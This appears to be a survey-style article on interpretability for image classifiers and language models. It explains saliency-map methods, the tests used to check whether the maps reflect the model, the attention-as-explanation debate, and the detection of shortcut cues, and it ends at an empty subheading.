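# Applying interpretability to image classifiers and language models: what has and has not worked in practice

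## Image classifiers, language models and what counts as a practical result

Interpretability is the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules that a modern image classifier or language model follows. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. Researchers have built many tools for examining these mechanisms and have tried to use them for practical tasks, such as finding out that a classifier relies on the wrong cue, repairing it, helping a doctor judge its output, and monitoring a deployed chatbot. Understanding what the tools measure requires a rough picture of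 the computation inside both kinds of model.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an eight-layer classifier. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its output is 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs.

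The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels across three colours, which slides over the picture two pixels at a time. At each stop the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then sets negative results to zero, keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and rescales what remains. This leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers, each showing where in the picture one pattern occurs. Layers two to five do much the same to the maps from the layer below, so their filters respond to patterns of patterns. The fifth layer ends in 256 maps of 6 by 6 numbers. Two further layers mix all of these together, and a final one produces a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$. A function called softmax converts the raw scores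 into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training starts from near-random weights. For each labelled photograph, the training program compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change with a small change to each weight. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Zeiler and Fergus went through the whole collection 70 times, which took twelve days on one graphics card.

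The later layers of an image classifier respond to more complex features than the early ones, although nobody specifies what each layer should respond to. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses back to the pixels that caused them. Layer two responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, layer three to textures such as mesh, layer four to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer five to whole objects in varied poses. One feature map in layer five responded strongly to photographs with no obvious common subject, and the trace showed that it was responding to grass in the background. Later layers also carry more of the information needed to name an object. Zeiler and Fergus trained a simple classifier on the output of layer one to sort a different collection of photographs, Caltech-101, and it reached 44.8% accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained on layer five reached 86.2%.

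A layer's *activations* are the numbers it computes for one input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with each input. Nearly every interpretability method reads activations, alters them, or works out how the output depends on them.

Many newer classifiers don't use the sliding filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and passes the sequence to a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image becomes 196 patches, which the model processes as it would 196 words. It reads the class scores off one extra position added to the sequence. This shared architecture is one reason why methods devised for text are now used in vision, and vice versa.

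### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chatbots are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

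The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. That list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical methods for language models, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

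The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in the weighted sum of their transformed activations. This lets the activations at "it" carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons multiplies a fixed output vector by a number that depends on how well the current activations match the neuron's input weights. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activations at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model uses the last position because only that position has access, through attention, to the whole text so far.

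*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 131 million activations, even counting only the running total after each layer.

Every block adds its output to a running total, so researchers can break the final scores down into a sum of contributions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. They can also intervene by removing one block's contribution, replacing it with the contribution from a different text, or adding something new, and then observe how the prediction changes.

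### The families of method

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports three things about a passage written by a language model called Steerling: the words in the prompt that contributed most to it, the internal concepts that contributed most, and the training passages most similar to it. The main types of interpretability method correspond roughly to these three kinds of information, with a further group for changing what the model does.

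A *saliency map*, also known as a feature attribution, gives each pixel or word a score meant to show how much it mattered to one prediction. The most direct way to make one is to cover or delete part of the input and record how the output changes. Other methods use gradients, and some of those measure change against a neutral *reference input* such as a black image.

*Concept tests* begin with an idea that people already have, such as stripes or a patient's age. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept, finds a direction in the activations that separates the two sets, and measures how much a class score changes along that direction.

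A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a chosen property of the input or output, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether an answer is false. Zeiler and Fergus's layer-by-layer classifiers were probes, though they weren't called that.

Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to address this problem. It is a separate network trained to approximate activations $x$ with a sum $\hat{x}$ of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as there are numbers in $x$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$, where $a$ lists how strongly each direction is present. The first term penalises inaccurate approximation, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers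 hope that each direction will stand for one thing that a person can name.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Editing* alters the weights to change a particular fact or behaviour without retraining the whole model.

Methods for *tracing a prediction to its training examples* estimate how the prediction would change if a given example were removed from the training data or given less weight. Influence functions, the best-known version, use gradients to make this estimate without retraining the model for each example. A looser alternative retrieves the training examples whose activations most resemble those for the prediction.

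In practice, researchers combine these. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) takes a single sparse-autoencoder direction from the image-processing part of a model that handles pictures and text. It adds this direction to the activations while the model processes a blank image, and prompts the model to describe the image. The description becomes the label for the direction.

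### When a result is practical

All of these methods produce output that looks informative, such as a heat map, a named direction or a list of training examples, but it is harder to say what would count as success. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging the work by what it lets people do. They call work that aims to explain a model actionable if it produces insights that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". Actions here are human decisions that would not have been made otherwise. The objectives include making a model perform better, making it safer and helping users trust it the right amount, but not producing a cleaner diagram of the model.

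They grade actionability on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings could help safety research to exact instructions with implementation details. *Validation* is how strong the evidence is that the action works, from an untested idea to systematic measurement of an outcome that matters outside the field.

The paper by Zeiler and Fergus contains work at both ends of the two scales. In one experiment, they slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped steeply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". This was evidence that the classifier responds to the object and not only to its surroundings. The experiment did not lead to a proposal to do anything differently,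 so it is low on both scales.

Zeiler and Fergus also visualised the first two layers of the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They found that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and that the second layer showed artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. So they shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from the model's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% in their own reproduction of the old network to 16.5%. This result ranks high on both scales because the visualisations led to exact design changes with a measured benefit on a standard test.

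For text, the contrast comes from Orgad and colleagues' own ratings. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks work like a memory: a neuron's input weights match a pattern, and its output vector is the content that the block adds when the pattern occurs. They recommended no action, and Orgad and colleagues put the proposal low on both scales. A year later Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which sharply lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then reran the noisy version many times, each time restoring the original activations for one layer and one token, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the result, feed-forward blocks at the subject's tokens retrieve the fact, and attention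 later carries it to the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues then changed stored facts by editing the feed-forward weights, and Orgad and colleagues put that work high on both scales.

The two scales don't measure whether a simpler method would have done as well, which matters a great deal to anyone with a job to do. A *simple baseline* is the easiest ordinary way to do the same job, such as prompting, fine-tuning (some further training on chosen examples) or checking accuracy by subgroup. Orgad and colleagues include comparison with such baselines in their evaluation criteria, and object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. If someone uses a sparse autoencoder to steer a model to refuse harmful requests, Orgad and colleagues want to know whether a well-chosen prompt would have done better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google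 DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly recommends designing new methods only after simple ones have failed. The team counts probing and steering as simple methods, along with prompting, so what counts as simple depends partly on who is doing the work.

A result is practical when someone acts differently because of it, towards a goal outside interpretability, and does better than they would have done with a simple baseline. The title of a reply by Hullman, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, points to a similar standard in economics and statistics. In decision theory, a piece of information is worth the expected payoff of the best decision one can make with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision one can make without it. An explanation that changes no decision is therefore worth nothing, however accurate it is.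 The payoff without the explanation should include what people could achieve with the simple baseline, because they would still have those simpler tools.

The standard is demanding when applied strictly. Zeiler and Fergus's filter change meets the requirements for action and goal, but it is unclear whether simpler methods would have worked as well. They also changed layer sizes without tying those changes to the visualisations. Widening the middle layers of the improved network cut its top-5 error by another half a point, although widening the last layers of the old network had left its error at 18.1%. Trial and error might have led to smaller filters too. The visualisations gave a reason to try smaller filters early, which was probably useful, but nobody measured how much it helped.

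### Explaining, debugging and understanding

People want explanations of models for at least three purposes, and a method that works well for one can be useless for the others.

A user wants help with a decision about a single case. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and gets little from learning which pixels had high scores. Success is measured by the quality or speed of the user's decisions, so testing it requires experiments with people. The explanation must be understandable and also *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. An explanation can easily be understandable without being faithful. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of a car, the most active feature map in layer five responded to lettering on the bodywork, but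 covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. Someone shown only that map would have gotten a plausible but mistaken account of the prediction. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), Luo, Ivison and colleagues report the view that an explanation which inspires trust without being accurate or faithful could be the worst case, since it may lead people to accept biased or wrong predictions.

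A developer wants to find a fault and remove it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not outside it. A developer who suspects a shortcut can work with output too rough for users, such as a ranked list of neurons or of suspicious training images, provided it leads to the fault. The developer can also test the explanation by removing the cue, which should improve accuracy on fish that nobody is holding if the diagnosis is right.

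A scientist wants to know how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic used on clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards, rather than adding and carrying as people would. Nobody needed that explanation to use or repair the model. Work of this kind succeeds if it correctly predicts what a model will do on new inputs, and Orgad and colleagues want it to continue. They give the example of the view that feed-forward blocks act as memories, which led to no practical recommendations in 2021 but later helped to motivate research on model editing. Sometimes the scientific result is also useful to people outside the field. Orgad and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that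 plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

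## Making a saliency map and testing whether it reflects the model

People can't tell whether a saliency map reflects the model just by looking at it. A map that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog looks right, but a program that traced the dog's outline without using the classifier would produce much the same picture. Researchers have therefore devised tests of whether a map depends on the model at all, and several popular methods do badly on them.

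### Four ways to make a map

The saliency map that takes the least computation is the plain gradient. The software holds the weights fixed and computes $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score $S_c$ for class $c$ would change with a small change to pixel $x_i$. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$, which a statistician would already examine to interpret the model. For a deep network, the gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input.

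Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how that can mislead, using a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1-x)$$

A function that is 0 at $x=0$, rises to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there has a gradient of 0 at $x=2$. A gradient map therefore assigns $x$ no importance at that point, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. A classifier's score can flatten in the same way once the evidence for a class is very strong.

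Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the software makes a series of blends between a reference image, such as a black one, and the photograph. It computes the gradient at each blend, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel and the same pixel in the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image. In the example above, with 0 as the reference input, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so the score is 1. This equals $f(2)-f(0)$ because the scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$,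 a property called *completeness*.

The scores depend on the choice of reference input. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, every black pixel scores zero against a black reference, including the pixels of a black cat.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified Integrated Gradients with axioms because they could think of no experiment that would distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved model. One axiom requires a non-zero score for any feature that changes the prediction when only that feature changes. Another requires identical maps for any two networks with identical outputs. These axioms still allow different maps. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over every order in which the features could change from the reference to the input, gives each feature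 half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) recounts how other researchers later found counterexamples to the 2017 claims that Integrated Gradients was the unique method of its kind, then proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These proofs don't show whether any such set captures what a radiologist wants to know.

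Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer and not on the pixels. That layer still records where things are, and its feature maps respond to whole objects and their parts. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ the number of positions in it, and $y^c$ the raw score for class $c$. Then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

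The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of map $k$ on the class score. Grad-CAM adds up the maps with these weights, drops the negative values, which tend to belong to other classes, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so it shows a blurred patch over a cat but not its stripes. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it is computed backward through the layers. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

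The remaining family of methods hides parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Occlusion, the grey-square experiment of Zeiler and Fergus, covers one part of the image at a time and maps how far the class score falls with the square at each position. LIME (2016) hides many regions at once. It divides the image into patches of similar colour and makes many copies, each with a random set of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the patch scores. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

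Methods that hide parts of an image measure real changes in the model's output, while the gradient only extrapolates them. But these methods need many runs of the model for each map, and the partly hidden images are unlike anything in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps closely resembled occlusion maps and took far less computation.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

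The easiest test needs no labels or retraining. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They started at the output and worked down through 17 blocks of layers, making a new map at each stage. They compared each new map with the original using rank correlation between pixel scores and two measures of visual similarity.

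Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the network were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, and the correlation between signed scores before and after randomization dropped to about zero. But the correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, so someone looking at the map would have noticed little wrong.

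Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the reference input, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradients are noise. Convolution also adds misleading detail. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient of a one-layer network with a single random filter and showed that it takes distinctive values wherever brightness changes sharply. The network's saliency map therefore looks like the output of an edge detector, even though the network has learned nothing.

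In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until each had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The networks' Integrated Gradients maps still showed recognisable handwritten digits, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures had influenced the result. A handwritten digit sits alone on a blank background, and most ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A correct map for the trained network should highlight that object, but a random network also responds to it because the picture contains little else. The two maps can therefore agree even when the saliency method is not at fault.

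So they built tasks in which a known part of the image determines the label. In one, each picture contained two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on such pairs. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network and both photographs for a random one. In another task, two networks saw the same digits with added shapes. One learned to name the digit and the other learned to name the shape, and the maps highlighted the correct item for each. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests.

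The objection is a good reason to reject the broad conclusion that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But on an ordinary single-object photograph, a user still can't tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything. The objection also implies, as Yona and Greenfeld point out, that passing the test is weak evidence. Both of their methods passed, and the test gave no reason to prefer either.

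### Deleting the pixels that rank highest

A more demanding test uses the ranking itself. If a map puts the most important pixels first, then removing pixels in that order should destroy the prediction quickly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the standard deletion score for an image of $N$ pixels as

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I^{(k)}\big)_t$$

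where $I^{(k)}$ is the image with its $k$ top-ranked pixels replaced by black, an average colour or a blur, and $f(\cdot)_t$ is the probability of the class in question. A low score is good. The companion insertion score starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels back, so there a high score is good.

A classifier may fail on a photograph with thousands of black specks simply because the image is out of distribution, unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with a constant value and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the training data now contains the same kind of alteration as the test data, any remaining loss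 of accuracy should reflect lost information. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and each level of removal. On artificial data with known uninformative features, accuracy after retraining held steady until 75% of the features had been removed, when the removals reached the informative ones.

On large image collections, three popular methods, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two later papers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained without the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing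 the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM reduced accuracy more. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also put Grad-CAM among the best methods, and noted that Integrated Gradients did badly despite satisfying its axioms. It used CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet because comparing eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, required training 120 networks.

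A limitation of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which can learn to use cues that the original ignored. If two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network relied heavily on one of them. So the 70% figure shows that the pixels Integrated Gradients ranks highest are not needed for the task, but it does not show that the original network didn't use them.

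The ranking of methods is also suspect. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers suspected that Grad-CAM scored well because its maps are smooth, and when they smoothed the maps from their own method, its score rose to match. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) made a more general criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished map uses no information from the model or the data, so by a basic result in information theory it cannot make the map more informative about the model. Yet such processing often improved ROAR scores, and blurrier maps tended to do better on CIFAR-10, house numbers and photographs of birds. The same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant of the test. A high ROAR score can therefore mean only that a map is blurry, which may partly explain Grad-CAM's lead over the pixel-level methods.

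### Comparing the map with a known location

Another approach is to compare the map with the area a person marked as the object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells of each Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared that box with the human-drawn one in ImageNet. The box or the class was wrong for 56.5% of photographs, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. The network misclassified 30.4% of the photographs, so neither error rate could be lower than that.

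Chest X-rays are a harder and more consequential case, because a doctor might use the map to find the disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested how well eight methods located abnormalities, whether their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and how consistent the maps were between separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one criterion. All eight located abnormalities less well than networks trained specifically to do so, and most were also less consistent. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate abnormalities, which is sound advice when there are training images on which somebody has marked the disease.

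*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Both the methods and the radiologists were measured against outlines that a separate group of radiologists had drawn on the same images. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, which are the ones a doctor would most want help with.

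Cedro and Chlebus (2026) report more recent figures in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They select as many top-ranked pixels as the expert's outline contains, and their main score is the share of those pixels that falls inside the outline. A useful baseline is the outline's share of the image, which is about what a random ranking would score. The table gives their results for DenseNet-121, the smallest classifier in their study, trained from scratch on each collection. Feature permutation, in the last column, swaps square patches between images and measures the effect on the output.

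| Images | Outline's share of image | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.383 | 0.293 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.283 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.336 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

The classifier did well, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one) of 0.99 or better on the first two collections and 0.86 on the third. The maps were mostly a little better than chance. For collapsed lungs, even the best method put about 97% of its top-ranked pixels outside the outline. These outlines cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a slightly displaced map can score very poorly. No method scored best on all three collections, which is a reason not to choose one by reputation.

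Low scores of this kind may mean that the map misrepresents the classifier, or that it correctly shows the classifier using something outside the outline. Cedro and Chlebus suspect the second for some of their models. Sundararajan and colleagues had made the same point about a butterfly whose leaf helped to identify it. Because a human outline marks only what ought to matter, distinguishing the two causes requires a test with a known answer, such as checking whether the map reveals a shortcut that researchers planted.

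### What a saliency map cannot reveal

The tests so far don't rule out that a better method would pass. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit for a large class of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if the scores it gives a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the scores it gives each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

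Suppose somebody wants to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether the output will rise if a certain feature increases slightly. They see the attribution scores and nothing else. Let *sensitivity* be their probability of saying yes when the truth is yes, and *specificity* their probability of saying no when the truth is no, each for the least favourable model. For any class of models that is moderately rich, as neural networks are, the theorem states that

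$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. No rule for reading the scores, however clever, is guaranteed to do better.

The one-variable example shows why. With the input at 2 and the reference at 0, the earlier function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ can be compared with $g(x)=x/2$ and with a function $h$ that climbs to 2 at $x=1$ and then falls to 1 at $x=2$. All three are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But if $x$ increases a little from 2, $f$ stays level, $g$ rises and $h$ falls. The score does not distinguish between these responses. With many features, the model can be a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity lets the same argument apply to each feature separately. A flexible network can therefore rise, fall or stay level near the input as each feature changes, without changing the total score.

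The argument depends on that flexibility. If the model is linear, the Integrated Gradients score is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, and dividing by $x_i-x'_i$ gives the slope exactly. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a method could still work on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data and found that conclusions drawn from the scores were often close to random there too.

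The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it is not a complete method. The gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes, which is what it measures. For larger changes, one can alter the feature and run the model again, as many times as necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this direct approach can outperform more complex attribution methods once the user has defined the question. It is also a simple baseline in the sense of the previous section. For example, someone who wants to know whether a higher income would change a credit decision can enter a higher income and rerun the model. A saliency map is a poor substitute for a direct test, and is more useful for suggesting which changes to test.

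### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights in text models are positive and sum to one, so a developer can display them as highlighting on the words without any extra method. Luo and colleagues list attention among the built-in explanations whose faithfulness later research has questioned, even though the weights take part in the computation.

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied classifiers of the time, in which a recurrent network read the text and a single attention layer combined its outputs into one summary for the final decision. For most tasks, the attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction,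 and a deliberate search often found weights that highlighted quite different words but gave nearly the same output. They argued that if two incompatible highlightings lead to the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They first set all the attention weights to be equal. Classifiers did almost as well this way on some of the datasets, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains predictions. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one example at a time and kept everything else frozen. In a real model, these weights are computed from parameters that are trained together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete alternative models to give the same predictions with different attention weights.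 This was possible to some extent, but it was harder than the earlier search had suggested, and the results varied between datasets.

They also used the weights in a much simpler classifier that looked at each word without its context. The original weights improved this classifier but the weights from the adversarial models did not, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered.

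The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights need not be the only explanation of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that they can still contain useful evidence. A developer looking for suspicious words can start with those that get high attention, then delete each one to see whether the prediction changes. But a bank that tells a customer "these words decided your case" needs attention to show which words decided it, and neither paper established that it does.

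Attention is harder to interpret in today's language models. They have dozens of layers, each with many sets of attention weights, and after the first few layers the activations at one word's position already contain information from other words. A large weight on that position is therefore no longer a large weight on the word itself. Some methods multiply the weights through the layers to trace them back to the input, but methods based on attention can miss everything that passes through other parts of the network, as Schinagl and colleagues note of vision transformers.

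### Larger models and newer methods

Much of this evidence comes from small, old networks, but greater scale has mostly not improved the results for vision models of moderate size. Cedro and Chlebus compared sizes within three families of classifier, from DenseNet-121 with 7 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million, using five saliency methods. The largest model in a family scored significantly best in only 11 of 90 comparisons. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. The significant differences were usually small.

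Pretraining on a large collection helped in 15 of 60 comparisons, failed to help in 15, and made no significant difference in the remaining 30. Cats and dogs were an encouraging exception. There, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gave the best result in seven of ten comparisons, and Grad-CAM reached 0.458 on it, the highest figure for that collection. Pretraining also typically made the maps depend more on the learned weights. These comparisons measure agreement with human outlines, so they can't rule out the possibility that larger models get more faithful maps that highlight other areas.

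Although saliency methods have changed, deletion and insertion are still the usual measures in 2026, and new methods are increasingly designed to optimize them directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps for a given classifier, using the deletion and insertion scores as its training objective. Gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing step of sorting pixels, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. Once trained, the network makes a detailed map in a single pass. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead run the model on many candidate masks to search for the small set of regions that best preserves its answer. They report the best scores so far for this kind of search on three ImageNet classifiers.

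A saliency method that optimises a faithfulness score will do well on it, so the score is no longer independent evidence that its maps reflect the model. Optimisation also worsens the old problem of unnatural images, because the optimiser can find specks that change the output for reasons unrelated to the original prediction. Schinagl and colleagues guard against such artefacts by hiding whole regions during training and varying the grid that defines those regions. Independent checks, such as randomising the model's weights or planting a shortcut, are more valuable for these methods than for older ones that don't optimise the score.

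Gu and colleagues also run a test closer to practical use, on two multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. When a model reported an object that wasn't there, applying a single mask to the picture corrected the answer in 94.4% of cases for one model and 96.0% for the other. These corrections are changes in the models' behaviour, and a reader can understand them without trusting a faithfulness score. But someone must already know that the answer is wrong, so the method doesn't yet help users decide which answers to distrust.

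## Finding out that a model relies on the wrong cue

Ordinary testing often fails to expose shortcuts like the anglers' fingers that helped some image models identify fish. Developers usually split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, so a shortcut that works on the first also works on the second. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) stamped a watermark on every photograph in a collection of faces, bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. A classifier trained to recognise smiles got 94.0% of the validation images right, because they had the same pattern of watermarks as the training images. It got 51.3% right, about chance, on test images in which the watermark was unrelated to the expression.

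Researchers call a model's reliance on the wrong cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. It is easier to use a saliency map to find such a shortcut than to outline a disease, because to find a shortcut the map only has to suggest something worth testing.

### From a pile of maps to a tested suspicion

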